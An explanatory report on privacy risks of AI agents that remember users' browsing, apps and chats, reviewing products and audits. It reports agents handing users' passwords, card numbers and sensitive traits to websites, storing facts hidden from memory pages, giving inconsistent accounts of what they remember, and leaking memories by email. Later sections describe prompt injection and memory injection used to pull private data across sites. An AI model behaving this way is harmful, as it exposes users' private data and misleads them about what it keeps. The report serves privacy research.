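# Privacy and data risks of AI agents that learn from a user's browsing, logged-in apps and task history

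## How does an agent turn browsing into lasting memory?

A browser agent is software that uses an AI model to read web pages and act in a browser on a user's behalf, such as by opening tabs, clicking buttons and filling in forms. Much of what people want done on the web requires a login, so these agents rely on the user's logged-in session, which is usually stored in cookies and lets the browser open an account without the user entering a password again. For example, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, ChatGPT can work in a person's regular Chrome browser, including on sites where they have already signed in, and can read an internal dashboard or complete a form there.

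If an agent has no memory, the user has to explain the project, the people and the files again for every task. The industry's solution is agent memory, which is information an agent stores and reuses in later sessions.

Agent memory is more like a written account of what the user was doing than an ordinary browser history. It can span several apps and include names and details from inside the pages, along with a guess at what the work was for. Browser history is a list of addresses, page titles and times that goes unused until someone searches it. With agent memory, the user doesn't have to look anything up, because the software adds the parts it identifies as relevant to a later request.

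An agent can build lasting memory from its own past work, as OpenAI's coding agent Codex does with its earlier conversations, or threads. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, Codex waits until a thread has been idle for a while, then uses one model to extract useful points and another pass to consolidate them across threads. The resulting files hold summaries, longer-lasting entries and supporting evidence, and Codex redacts secrets such as passwords from the fields it generates. One setting keeps any thread that used web search or outside tools out of memory.

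An agent can also form memories through a connector, an authorised link that lets it read an app's data directly instead of through the displayed page. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists content from connected apps, such as Gmail, among the sources ChatGPT may remember from.

Software can also build memories by watching the user, and OpenAI has built three versions of this. Its Atlas browser made "browser memories" from the pages people visited. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business* (2026), list 9 August as Atlas's last day. Chronicle, a research preview from April 2026, made memories from screenshots. Computer History, released on 13 August 2026, makes them from clicks, typing and on-screen text. According to Vaughan's *Computer History* (2026), Codex's own memory captures what the agent did, while Computer History captures what the user did, including work that didn't involve the agent.

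### What Computer History captures

Computer History runs in the ChatGPT desktop app on macOS, for Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, and is off by default. Its raw capture, the first record of activity, comes through the Mac's accessibility system. Apple built that system to let screen readers describe a display to blind users, so apps already expose their window titles, text and button names to it in a form software can read. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*, lists the recorded events as clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts, app switches and whatever context the accessibility system exposes. According to OpenAI's release notes, Computer History does not capture screenshots, screen recordings, microphone input or system audio. It also excludes private browsing.

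A record without pictures can still be detailed, as the security company Kaspersky shows in *Dear diary*. When someone watches a video, the feature cannot capture the footage, but it can read the window title, the site's name and the description under the player. For photographs, it gets file and folder names. For a video call, it gets only the title of the meeting window, unless live captions are on, in which case it can also read the words of the call. Kaspersky also reports a test by digital forensics researchers in which two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 events, or roughly one every two seconds.

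Accounts disagree about whether the feature records what users type or only that they typed, which would reveal far less. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* that it logs keystrokes. Vaughan says typing is "summarised structurally, not verbatim", but cites no source. Kaspersky says the feature reads text as the user types it into a field, except in password fields that show dots.

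OpenAI says the system uses interaction events "along with text and other context available through macOS accessibility features", as quoted in Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*. The system therefore collects text, but it is unclear from this wording whether the log holds each keystroke or only the contents of a field.

Part of the conflict probably comes from confusing the raw events with the summaries that Computer History eventually writes. The summaries do paraphrase, so Vaughan's description fits them well enough. It has no visible support as a description of the raw events, and Kaspersky contradicts it. Anyone deciding whether to turn the feature on should assume that anything they type in an unmasked field can enter the raw capture.

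### From events to a memory file

The events first go into the ChatGPT app's storage area on the Mac, which other apps cannot open without specific permission. They stay there for up to 48 hours, during which the app periodically sends them to OpenAI's servers. There, a temporary Codex session, separate from the user's visible chats, condenses them into text. Tarre reports that OpenAI says it does not keep the event files after processing, unless the law requires it, and does not train models on them.

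The activity leaves the Mac once to be summarised, and the finished summaries return as files. Parts of a summary leave again whenever a chat uses them. Coverage of the launch often describes the memories as local, which is true of where the files are stored but misleading about how they are created.

A company could do the first of those steps on the device instead. OpenAI let Atlas users on macOS 26 choose to have their own machine summarise web pages, so the page contents never went to OpenAI's servers.

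The process produces derived data, which is anything computed from raw capture, such as summaries, inferred facts and search indexes. The best public look at such data is MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History*, in which a reviewer turned the feature on and opened the files it produced while the review was under way. A new entry appeared every ten minutes. Each was a Markdown file (plain text with light formatting marks) with a short header giving a title, a description and the apps in use, followed by a paragraph of narrative. The published example describes the user refining a particular section of an article in a note-taking app, consulting OpenAI's documentation in Safari, briefly exchanging messages with a named colleague, checking some settings and queuing a screenshot for an upload that did not appear to finish.

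The next part of the file, headed "Important non-obvious context about the user", identifies the note, the screenshot, the internal upload tool and the colleague. It also records that the ChatGPT settings window was open at a certain minute, "likely related to the same Computer History article context". The quoted phrase is an inference about why the person had the window open, but the file stores it alongside the observed facts. A step-by-step account of the ten minutes follows.

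The entry ran to just under 700 words. If every ten-minute window in an eight-hour day produced as much, the day would fill 48 files with about 33,000 words, though quiet stretches presumably produce less. The entry is still heavily compressed, because at the rate in Kaspersky's forensic figure, ten minutes would contain nearly 300 events, which leaves an average of two or three words for each.

The files go into a folder named "skysight" inside Codex's memory directory in the user's home folder. Computer History does not encrypt them, and other programs running under the same Mac account can read them. The user can also read them, in the folder or in a timeline within the app, and can delete entries one at a time.

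### What changed from Chronicle

According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI describes Computer History as a rebuilt system rather than a renamed one, and that description is accurate for the capture stage. Chronicle needed the Mac's Screen Recording permission, but Computer History does not. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, the older system saved screen images to a temporary folder and used background agents to process them. A Codex session on OpenAI's servers could then receive selected frames, the text that character-recognition software extracted from them, timing information and local file paths.

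A screenshot captures everything visible, including photographs, charts and notifications from other apps. An event stream omits the pixels but, unlike a still image, records a sequence of actions, including which button someone pressed and the order in which they moved between windows. It is reasonable to call Computer History less intrusive than screenshots when it comes to images. The comparison is less clear for text, because accessibility data arrives as characters and needs no recognition step that might misread them.

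OpenAI warned Chronicle's users that the feature used up their usage allowance quickly. Tarre reports that the company says the new system needs fewer tokens, the units of text it uses to meter its models.

After capture, the two designs work similarly. In both, a temporary session on OpenAI's servers writes unencrypted Markdown files, which are stored on the user's Mac and used in later sessions.

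### How memory returns in a later task

Retrieval begins when a user makes a request that depends on their earlier activity, such as OpenAI's example, "Find the planning document I was working on yesterday." The software searches the memory files, picks out what seems relevant and sends it to OpenAI's model with the request. Tarre notes that the software may also send interaction events, so the model sometimes gets more than the summary.

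The memory often serves as a pointer. If it shows that a plan was in a certain Google Doc or Slack conversation, ChatGPT can read that source directly. A short summary can therefore lead the agent to much more material than it contains. For example, if the memory file records where a contract was, an agent with a connector or logged-in session that opens the contract can read it, even if the file contains none of its text.

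The last step is automating work the user seems to repeat. Some timeline entries suggest a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for that work. The user can also ask for one with a request like "I just did X. Turn it into a skill", as the MacStories review puts it. OpenAI had released a more deliberate version, Record & Replay, in June 2026. It lets the user choose when to start recording and which workflow to demonstrate once for Codex to copy, whereas Computer History is already recording and suggests what might be worth keeping.

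The benefits are clear for anyone who works across many apps. The MacStories reviewer asked Codex what the day's work had been and what a conversation with a colleague had covered, and got short, correct answers. When the reviewer asked it to send that colleague the draft, Codex found the file and placed it in the right Messages thread. Apple's Siri pasted the article's raw text into the message when given the same request. People who never find time to build an automation may get one by doing the task as usual. People returning to a project after a week away get a record of where they stopped.

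This account comes from one enthusiastic reviewer after a few hours' use, so it shows that the feature can work but is weak evidence of how much time it saves. OpenAI itself is cautious about memory's reliability, and advises Codex users to keep any rule that must always apply in a written instruction file and to treat memory as a helpful extra.

### Five tabs on one morning

Marta, a hypothetical user, manages operations at a small design firm. She has switched on Computer History, let it cover every website, and opened five tabs in an ordinary browser window between 9:00 and 9:20.

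| Tab | What the raw capture could contain | What a summary might keep |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | Employees' names and pay on the page; the overtime figure Marta types | She corrected one designer's overtime for the month |
| Client email | The text of the thread; her reply as she writes it | The client wants delivery moved to the 14th, and she agreed |
| Medical portal | Page headings, appointment details, the wording of a test result | She read a test result and booked a follow-up |
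| Project board | Task titles, colleagues' names, the cards she clicks | She marked the delivery task as at risk |
| News | Headlines and article text | She read a story about interest rates |

Her passwords are not recorded, because those fields are masked. Everything else is sent together to OpenAI's servers for summarising, including her medical test result, the overtime and the headlines. Her visit to the medical portal would not have been recorded if she had opened it in a private window or put it on the exclusion list.

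Each returned summary covers a stretch of time, so it can mix subjects. If Marta looked at the portal between answering the client and updating the board, all three are likely to be in the same file. The real entry that MacStories published includes a private exchange of messages in the middle of an account of writing an article.

At 3 p.m. she asks ChatGPT to draft a note to the client about the new date. The memory identifies the email thread and the board, and the agent opens both through her logged-in sessions and writes a good draft. The agent needed two of the five rows for this. A month later, after she has copied overtime from the board into payroll for the third time, the timeline might offer to turn the chore into a skill.

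### The company version

Besides the personal memory described so far, many firms keep a company knowledge graph, a shared store of people, projects, documents and the links between them, which staff and agents can query. Atlassian, the maker of the project tracker Jira and the document tool Confluence, calls its version the Teamwork Graph. It links a task to the person responsible for it, the page that describes it and the goal it serves, and connectors bring in material from other companies' products, such as Google Drive and Slack. Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, uses the graph to answer questions like who is working on a delivery and what is delaying it, drawing only on information the person asking is allowed to see.

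In September 2025 Atlassian agreed to buy The Browser Company, the maker of the browser Dia, for $610 million. Dia's built-in assistant can read the user's open tabs. When Dia opened to testers in June 2025, an optional setting already let the assistant use the past seven days of browsing history as context. Atlassian presented the purchase as a step towards a browser for office work, with a personal memory connecting a worker's apps, tabs and tasks.

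Information can move from the graph to the browser, as when an employee reading a client's email asks the assistant about the project and the answer draws on Jira and Confluence. If information also moved from the browser into the graph, pages that one employee had read would become entries that colleagues' agents could query. Atlassian's pitch for Dia describes a "personal" memory that serves the individual worker, and the graph gets its data from Atlassian's own apps and from connectors. The fact that Atlassian owns both products is not evidence that browsing data enters the shared graph.

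If Marta's firm used Jira for its project board, the delivery task would be in the Teamwork Graph whether or not she opened the tab that morning. The client's email would be there if the firm had connected its mail system, and the overtime correction would be there if it had connected payroll. The news story and the test result have no connector, so they could reach the graph only if someone built a way to send it data from the browser.

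## What do these tools collect and infer about a person?

Help pages describe what a product is supposed to record. To check what products actually record, researchers have intercepted the traffic leaving a browser, read real users' memory entries, and planted invented facts in accounts to see which ones came back. These audits did not cover Computer History or Dia, but the browser extensions and chatbots they examined handle much of the same personal text.

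### What browser extensions sent from private pages

The most detailed traffic audit covers AI browser extensions, which are add-ons that put a chat panel beside a web page and can read the page. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them in its March preprint. The final version, published in August, covers nine, with between 30,000 and 4 million installs each.

The researchers routed a laptop's traffic through a program that decrypts and logs it, so they could read what each extension sent. They then tested every extension on 20 websites. Ten were public, and ten held private information behind a login, including a university health portal, an email account, a site where students see their grades and the US tax agency's refund page. They signed in with their own accounts, asked the extension to summarise the page and then asked it a question about the contents.

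Most of the extensions sent page contents to their makers' servers, even from the health portal, and sometimes sent the page's complete HTML, which contains all of its text. One extension, Merlin, also sent what the researchers typed into forms, including a social security number on the tax site. Another, Harpa, collected complete health records, grades and private messages, despite the statement "we do not collect or sell userdata" on its page in Chrome's extension store. Harpa also kept the user's whole chat history in the browser and sent it to the company with every new question.

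An extension can't summarise a page without reading it, so some collection is unavoidable. According to *Big Help or Big Brother?*, UC Davis' own account of the work, some extensions collected everything on the page whatever the user asked, while others collected only what was visible on the screen. A few also passed identifiers or the user's questions to outside analytics companies.

The preprint calls the collection of medical and student records a clear violation of HIPAA and FERPA, the US laws that protect such records. Traffic logs alone can't establish a violation, because those laws mainly bind hospitals, insurers and schools, and here the patient or student had installed the extension.

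Perplexity's extension avoided the problem by sending only the page's address. The company's server then fetched the page without the user's login, so it could get only the public version. As a result, the extension can't help with private pages. Wiseone, which is in the preprint but not the final version, asked for permission on each new site. Every extension failed to read some parts of banking, dating and streaming pages, but this protection was accidental and an update could remove it.

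These extensions collected less than Computer History does in one respect. They gathered data when someone used them, and the researchers found no sign that they monitored ordinary scrolling, clicking or navigation. However, some started automatically whenever the user ran a web search.

### How the researchers detected profiling

To test whether the extensions remembered people, the researchers invented a rich man from southern California who was born in 1989 and loved horses. They revealed his location, age, gender, wealth and interests one at a time and asked a yes-or-no question after each. For example, one prompt mentioned his date of birth while asking what his generation had in common with the current one, and the next asked whether he was born in the 1980s.

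At the end, the researchers asked for three holiday activities, first in the same tab and then in a new one. If the suggestions in the new tab included polo or riding, the extension had probably kept the profile from the first tab. They chose horses because a model might suggest hiking to anyone.

They ran the test in four ways. In one they typed the facts as searches or questions, in another they only browsed ten revealing pages, and in a third they also had the extension summarise those pages. The fourth was a control, in which they revealed nothing beforehand. They repeated each prompt three times and took the majority answer.

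In the final version of their paper, Vekaria and colleagues report that the Monica and Sider extensions profiled the user on all five traits, both within a tab and across tabs. Harpa personalised its answers only within the same tab. Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of profiling.

The preprint's detailed results show that typing mattered far more than browsing. After plain browsing, Monica and Sider answered the five questions as they had in the control run, with yes to the age and horse questions and no to the other three. They had no evidence for those yes answers in the control run. Only MaxAI, on two traits, and Merlin, on one, did better after browsing than in the control run. The audit is therefore good evidence that some extensions reused what people typed, but weak evidence that they built profiles from pages people merely visited.

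All of this describes products from early 2025, and later studies have mostly addressed different questions. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, searched 5,551 AI-themed extensions for ones that secretly steal data. Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions* covers a 2026 review of 442 AI extensions by Incogni, a company that sells privacy services. The review examined the permissions the extensions request and the data collection they declare, but these can't show what data the extensions actually send.

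Two audits measured traffic, but only from chatbots. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) covers the 20 most popular, and *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) covers 42 chat platforms. Neither repeats the UC Davis tests on private pages, so it is unclear whether Merlin, for instance, still collects what people type into forms.

### What ChatGPT saved about real users

Network traffic shows what data reaches a company, but not what its software keeps. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the memories ChatGPT had saved about 80 regular users, recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The participants requested copies of their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated them to the study. Each had held at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days of active use.

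The files contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the 80 people. Only 84 of these, or 4%, followed a message explicitly asking ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detected request.

That 96% is probably a little too high. The researchers found requests by searching for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory", so they would have missed requests worded differently. The phrases they list are English, but 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. Still, ChatGPT started most of the entries itself unless the search missed a very large number of requests.

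The researchers then had an AI model, GPT-4o, label the contents. It found personal data, as the GDPR defines it, in 28% of entries. It also put 7% in the law's "special categories", which cover especially sensitive matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation. Many entries concerned trivial things, but 54% of participants had at least one special-category entry, and 35% had one about their health. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks.

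About half of the entries (52%) contained psychological information, such as a belief, a wish or an emotion. One example describes a user's fear of failure when making major career decisions. Someone might mention this fear while asking for help with a job application, without expecting it to come up again.

The model's labels are approximate. Two of the researchers checked 100 English entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but the model agreed with them only 74% of the time on average. The sample was also mostly men (58 of 80) and included only people willing to share their chats. People with more sensitive chats may have declined to take part, so the study may understate how much sensitive material ChatGPT saves.

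Most of the memory entries were faithful to what people had said, with 84% resting directly on the user's own words or context. Errors in the memory therefore offer users little privacy protection.

### Five agents and 83 invented facts

A data file from a company shows only what the company puts in it. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) avoided this limit in *FORGETMENOT* by giving agents made-up facts and then trying to retrieve them. They tested ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Replika, a companion chatbot.

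Researchers invented two people and gave each of them 83 attributes in 11 categories, including a passport number, a blood type, a bankruptcy and a history of drug use. They chose rare values so that a correct answer was unlikely to be a lucky guess. A program then chatted with each agent through its ordinary website, because the versions for software developers don't have long-term memory.

In the ordinary chats, the invented user revealed the facts while getting help with tasks such as writing emails or planning finances, without asking the agent to remember anything. Afterwards the researchers checked the agent's memory page, asked the agent what it remembered in general and asked it about each fact directly. They also tried indirect prompts, such as a task the agent could complete properly only by using a particular fact.

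The researchers repeated the questions with everything left in place, with only the chat history deleted, and with both the chats and the saved memories deleted. They ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts in June and July 2026. An AI model graded the answers and matched human graders 99% of the time on a sample of 500.

| Agent | Facts stored after ordinary chats | Facts visible on the memory page | Facts stored after pasted text with memory cues | Average leakage rate after full deletion |
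|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7% | 39.8% | 84.3% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 33.7% | 0% | 44.6% | 3.7% |
| Copilot | 39.8% | 0% | 65.1% | 10.4% |
| Claude | 31.3% | 25.3% | 47.0% | 2.1% |
| Replika | about 59% | 38.6% | about 47% | 15.4% |

The first three columns give shares of the 83 facts, measured after the researchers had deleted the chat history but kept the saved memory. A fact counts as stored if it was on the memory page or if the agent revealed it when asked. The visible share is from the ordinary chats. The last column, the leakage rate, is the share of the agent's responses that contained the correct fact. Replika's two storage figures are calculated from the averages Jarin and colleagues give for all five agents.

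#### What the agents stored and what users could see

ChatGPT stored 67 of the 83 facts, including every one about finances, drug and alcohol use, and painful events such as divorce or bankruptcy. Claude stored the fewest, 26, and kept no identifiers such as names or phone numbers. But those 26 included every financial fact, so an agent that stores few facts can still store sensitive ones.

The researchers report that visible memory showed fewer facts than they could recover, with an average gap of about 20 percentage points. That figure is a share of all 83 facts, including those a tool never stored, so it understates the gap for a user. ChatGPT's memory page showed 33 of the 67 facts it had stored, about half. Gemini and Copilot showed none, though they had stored 28 and 33. Claude's page was the most complete, showing 21 of 26.

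Asking an agent what it remembered did not reliably produce a full list. When asked "What do you remember about me?", ChatGPT gave 26 facts and Claude only five. In one exchange, Copilot denied having the user's date of birth when asked directly, then gave it when prompted indirectly. Replika revealed no health facts when asked directly, but always revealed them when the researchers asked for help with a task that required them.

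These results show that the agents could still reach facts missing from the memory page, but not where those facts were stored. They might have been in a hidden part of the saved memory, or in copies of the chats that the company had not finished deleting. Either way, users can't remove these facts because they can't see them.

#### Pasted text that triggers memory

People often paste emails and notes into an agent, and these sometimes contain phrases like "remember this" that are meant for someone else. Jarin and colleagues pasted in personal text with such phrases, then asked for something ordinary, like a summary, in the next message. They call this "stealth memory injection". It resembles prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the content it reads as instructions, but here the user may have pasted the text innocently.

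Compared with ordinary chats, the share of facts stored rose by 25 percentage points for Copilot, 16 for Claude and 11 for Gemini. ChatGPT's share was already close to the maximum, and Replika's fell. Claude went from storing no identifiers to storing half of them, including email addresses, phone numbers and legal names. Gemini went from storing none of the painful life events to storing all of them.

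The phrases may not be the only cause, because ordinary chats spread the facts over 10 to 14 exchanges, while the pasted text presented them in one block. In a smaller comparison with 12 facts, most agents stored more from pasted text than from direct requests to remember the facts one by one, which suggests that the dense block of personal detail also made a difference. Every test passage contained memory cues by design, so the results don't show how often this happens with real emails.

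#### Disclosure by email

An agent can also reveal remembered information to other people when it acts for the user, such as by sending an email. The researchers tested this only with Gemini, because the other agents did not send emails on their own in the tests. They counted a fact as leaked only if it reached the recipient and had not appeared anywhere in the current conversation.

Gemini sent the targeted fact in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 facts leaked at least once. They included a home address, an immigration status, emergency surgery after a miscarriage and heavy drinking with blackouts. Identifiers leaked much less often, at about 10%.

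Each prompt targeted a particular fact, so 31.9% is not the chance that an everyday email would contain a secret. But the test shows that someone who can influence what the agent writes, such as through text the user pastes in, may be able to draw on memories from unrelated chats.

#### What came back after deletion

The researchers deleted everything the controls allowed, waited 48 hours and asked again. Every agent still revealed something in at least some tests. ChatGPT disclosed matters such as sexual orientation and drug use, and Replika disclosed information about self-harm.

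Deletion reduced leakage considerably on average, but it worked poorly in some cases. After ordinary chats, ChatGPT answered 35.0% of the direct questions correctly when only the chat history was deleted, and this fell only to 26.7% when the saved memories were deleted too. Copilot's rate fell only from 24.8% to 23.8%. Claude's fell from 10.1% to 0.6% and Gemini's from 10.3% to zero, although Gemini's option for deleting memories was missing, so the researchers could only delete its chats.

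Copilot did far better after the pasted-text sessions, where leakage fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. The test's design doesn't obviously explain why deletion would work in one case and not the other, and with only two invented people, the difference could be due to chance. Some correct answers might also be guesses, since gender is much easier to guess than an unusual surname. But guessing is unlikely to explain most of the leakage, because the agents also reproduced details such as a diagnosis of ulcerative colitis and an approved work visa.

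The study covers conversational memory on free accounts, not passive capture of browsing. All the information its invented users gave the agents came through chats. Computer History can collect facts that nobody gave to an AI system, such as the wording of Marta's test result, and the study's figures don't measure how many of those it would keep or reveal. The figures do show that users can't assume that a memory page is complete or that an agent will store only what they asked it to.

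### Secrets that appear when facts are combined

The tests described so far looked for facts that someone stated outright, but a model can also infer facts that nobody stated. An experiment by Staab and colleagues, cited by Vekaria and colleagues, found that a language model could guess private attributes with 85% accuracy from people's posts on sites like Reddit. Long-term memory may allow further inferences by combining facts from different days that were harmless on their own.

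Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, give an example that is easy to adapt to Marta. Suppose her agent's memory picks up three facts in separate sessions:

- Marta has an appointment on 3 June.
- She booked that appointment with the code K7.
- According to a public directory, K7 is a counselling programme at the Elm Street clinic.

Together, the three facts reveal that Marta is going to counselling at the Elm Street clinic on 3 June. All three are needed, because the first gives the date, the second connects her to the programme, and the third explains what K7 means. If she later asks for a packing list for her appointment, the agent could head it "For your counselling session at Elm Street". That information isn't needed there, and she may forward the list to someone.

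This is hard to prevent by screening each memory as the software saves it, because the software may save the date before the directory entry that makes it sensitive. Marta could also read all three entries herself and find nothing worth deleting.

#### How MemJoin tests for it

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called MemJoin to measure how often this happens. It contains 288 invented cases, each with a secret that links a person to a sensitive service, a place and a date. The full set of sessions reveals the secret, but no single session does. The researchers checked this by having AI models try to infer the secret from each session alone and then from all the sessions together.

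The agent then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require the secret. In one case, the user wants to tell a letting office that a payment date has changed, and the secret is that the payment is part of a repayment plan for overdue rent. The model also gets a short instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task doesn't need.

The researchers tested six memory systems, which write and retrieve an agent's memories. Each passed up to five memories to the same language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote the answer. They ran every case three times and counted it as a disclosure only if at least two of the answers gave the service, place and date and tied them to the right person. Under this strict standard, an answer that revealed the counselling but left out the date would not count.

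| What the model received | Cases with the secret disclosed | Trials in which all the needed details reached the model | Disclosure rate in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories from A-Mem | 13.9% | 100% | 14.4% |
| Memories from MemGPT | 11.1% | 100% | 10.8% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 9.4% | 64.8% | 14.1% |
| Memories from SimpleMem | 9.4% | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| Memories from MemoryBank | 8.7% | 98.4% | 10.8% |
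| Memories from LangMem | 5.9% | 60.2% | 13.8% |
| The full history | 22.9% | 100% | 22.9% |
| No history | 0% | 0% | – |

LangMem looks safest in the first column mainly because it lost some of the details. In trials where all the details reached the model, the model revealed the secret almost as often with LangMem as with A-Mem, the system with the most disclosures. A low score can therefore mean that a memory system loses information rather than protecting it.

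The model generally disclosed less with a memory system than with the full conversation history, but memory systems also caused some new leaks. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed a secret using A-Mem, it did not do so when given the original conversations. Organising facts into notes can apparently make a connection between them easier to spot.

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with seven models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, in some cases both with and without extended reasoning. Every combination of model and memory system led to some disclosure, at rates from 0.7% to 20.1%. The models were fairly small, with 3 to 31 billion parameters, and they struggled with the tasks. Qwen3.5-9B met the completion criteria in only 14% to 20% of cases, depending on the memory system. A stronger model might be better at leaving out irrelevant details, or better at joining the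 clues, and MemJoin's results don't show which effect would be larger. The researchers also didn't test real users or have people systematically check the AI graders' judgements of the answers.

#### Breaking the links between facts

If the danger comes from combining facts, removing the clues that connect them should reduce it. To test this, the researchers took names and identifiers that appeared in several records and replaced them with a different label each time. In the 207 cases where the service, place and date all remained visible, disclosure still fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT. The model still had access to the same sensitive words, but fewer clues linked them to one person.

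Those links also help make memory useful. Removing them hardly changed A-Mem's task completion across nearly all the cases, but the model refused more requests and gave less helpful answers on tasks that depended on the content of the memories. Masking the personal details themselves eliminated the disclosures but cut A-Mem's task completion from 20.2% to 5.2%. Telling the model more firmly to protect privacy reduced disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9% with MemGPT, but only from 13.9% to 13.2% with A-Mem.

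A filter that checked the finished answer did better, removing all of A-Mem's disclosures and nearly all of MemGPT's without lowering overall task completion. But the researchers gave the filter instructions on what information each task was allowed to reveal, which a real product might lack.

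## How can remembered data reach websites and other outsiders?

What an agent remembers can reach the owners of the websites it visits, anyone who can post text on those sites, and outsiders who deal with the agent directly. Browsers have long kept one site's data away from another by restricting the code on web pages, but an agent works differently.

### The same-origin policy

Browsers use the same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, to stop a script on one site from reading another site's data. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines an origin as the combination of a web address's scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number. Pages that differ in any of the three have separate origins.

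If Marta has her payroll page open in one tab and a news site in another, the browser's same-origin policy stops scripts on the news site from reading the salaries. The policy also applies when one page displays another inside a frame, as many pages do with adverts. Marta can still copy a salary from one tab and paste it into another, because the policy doesn't restrict her own actions.

A browser agent can automatically move data between sites by reading and typing it, as a person would. Everything it reads during a task can stay in its context, the text its model works from. If the agent reads salaries on one site and they are still in its context when it fills in a form on another, it can type them into the form. The browser's same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because it only restricts how scripts on one site access data from another.

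*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, University of Washington, 2026) tested how seven AI browsers handle this separation. The researchers built test pages on different domains and questioned each agent by hand in late January and early February 2026.

| Browser | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types into pages when asked | Uses past chats across tabs |
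|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

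The most useful agents were generally the most exposed. Firefox's agent received a page's text only when the user clicked a button to summarise it, and could not act on the page. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the page displayed as dots.

### Details an agent volunteers

An agent can give away personal data without any attack. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, ran 15 measurements on eight agents and found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least two in each agent. They counted only problems that a person using the underlying browser directly would not have faced. For agents built on Chromium, Chrome's open-source base, they compared against Chrome.

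The total of 30 includes very different problems. Seven involve only the agent sending pages to a model on a company's servers, and six are failures to warn users about known phishing sites. Another six, the most relevant to memory, involve agents giving personal information to websites.

To test for this, the researchers invented a woman called Sarah and gave the agents her details through personalisation settings, a connected Gmail account, saved memories or earlier messages, and the browser's autofill, depending on what each product supported. They then asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a test site. One version of the shoe page showed the price but offered a discount in return for personal details, while another hid the price until the visitor entered them.

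Three agents gave websites personal details that Sarah had told them earlier in chat. Claude Computer Use and Browserbase's Director entered her email address, postcode, password, age, gender, sexual orientation and race, even when the price was already visible. Director also entered her credit card number. Claude Computer Use stated that it would do the same, but a safety alert stopped it. Claude for Chrome gave only her age and postcode, and only when the page did not show the price.

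ChatGPT Agent did not pass on Sarah's stored details, but in one instance it worked out a postcode from its internet address and submitted that. Agents that kept her details private mostly entered made-up values or reported that they couldn't get the price. Some other agents disclosed almost anything they knew when a web form requested it. The test used one invented person and purpose-built pages, so it can't measure how often real users lose data this way.

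The researchers also tested cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept or reject tracking. Four agents accepted all cookies in at least one of three page designs: ChatGPT Agent, Claude Computer Use, Amazon's Nova Act and the open-source Browser Use. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Computer Use did so only when the page hid its content until they accepted or rejected cookies, although rejecting them would also have revealed it. Browser Use accepted cookies on every page when it ran in Chromium, because it came with an extension that dismisses banners by accepting cookies. Claude for Chrome rejected cookies when a banner got in its way, Comet blocked the banners, and Google's Project Mariner told the user about them.

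Wang and colleagues looked for accidental data transfers between sites in BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser. They placed a private page inside a frame on a public one and asked the agent to summarise the whole page in a text box. The private data reached the public page in every run. When the agent instead visited the two pages one after the other, with no hostile text on either, they saw no leaks.

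Accidental copying therefore seems dangerous mainly when private and public content share a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that modern sites generally keep secret information out of frames on other sites, so such pages should be uncommon.

### Hostile text on a page

Prompt injection makes leaks between separate pages much more likely, because text planted on one site can direct the agent to take data from another. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in browsers that give their agents access across sites, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

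Researchers demonstrated data theft in Atlas's Agent Mode. In one version, a page stole the contents of a frame embedded in it, and in another, the frame stole from the page containing it, as an advert might take text from an email site. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the access such an attack needs, but the researchers didn't find a prompt injection that worked on them. They tried only simple instructions, so this isn't good evidence that the three could withstand a determined attacker.

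Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed. In each run, an agent first did a task on an invented private page, such as a bank account, an inbox or a staff portal. It then did an ordinary task on an imitation public site where the researchers had planted hostile text. They counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the private data the attacker wanted.

In their tests, Atlas leaked data in a total of 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 92 of 150. The researchers ran both products by hand, only three times for each pair of sites, so the totals are more reliable than the results for any one pair.

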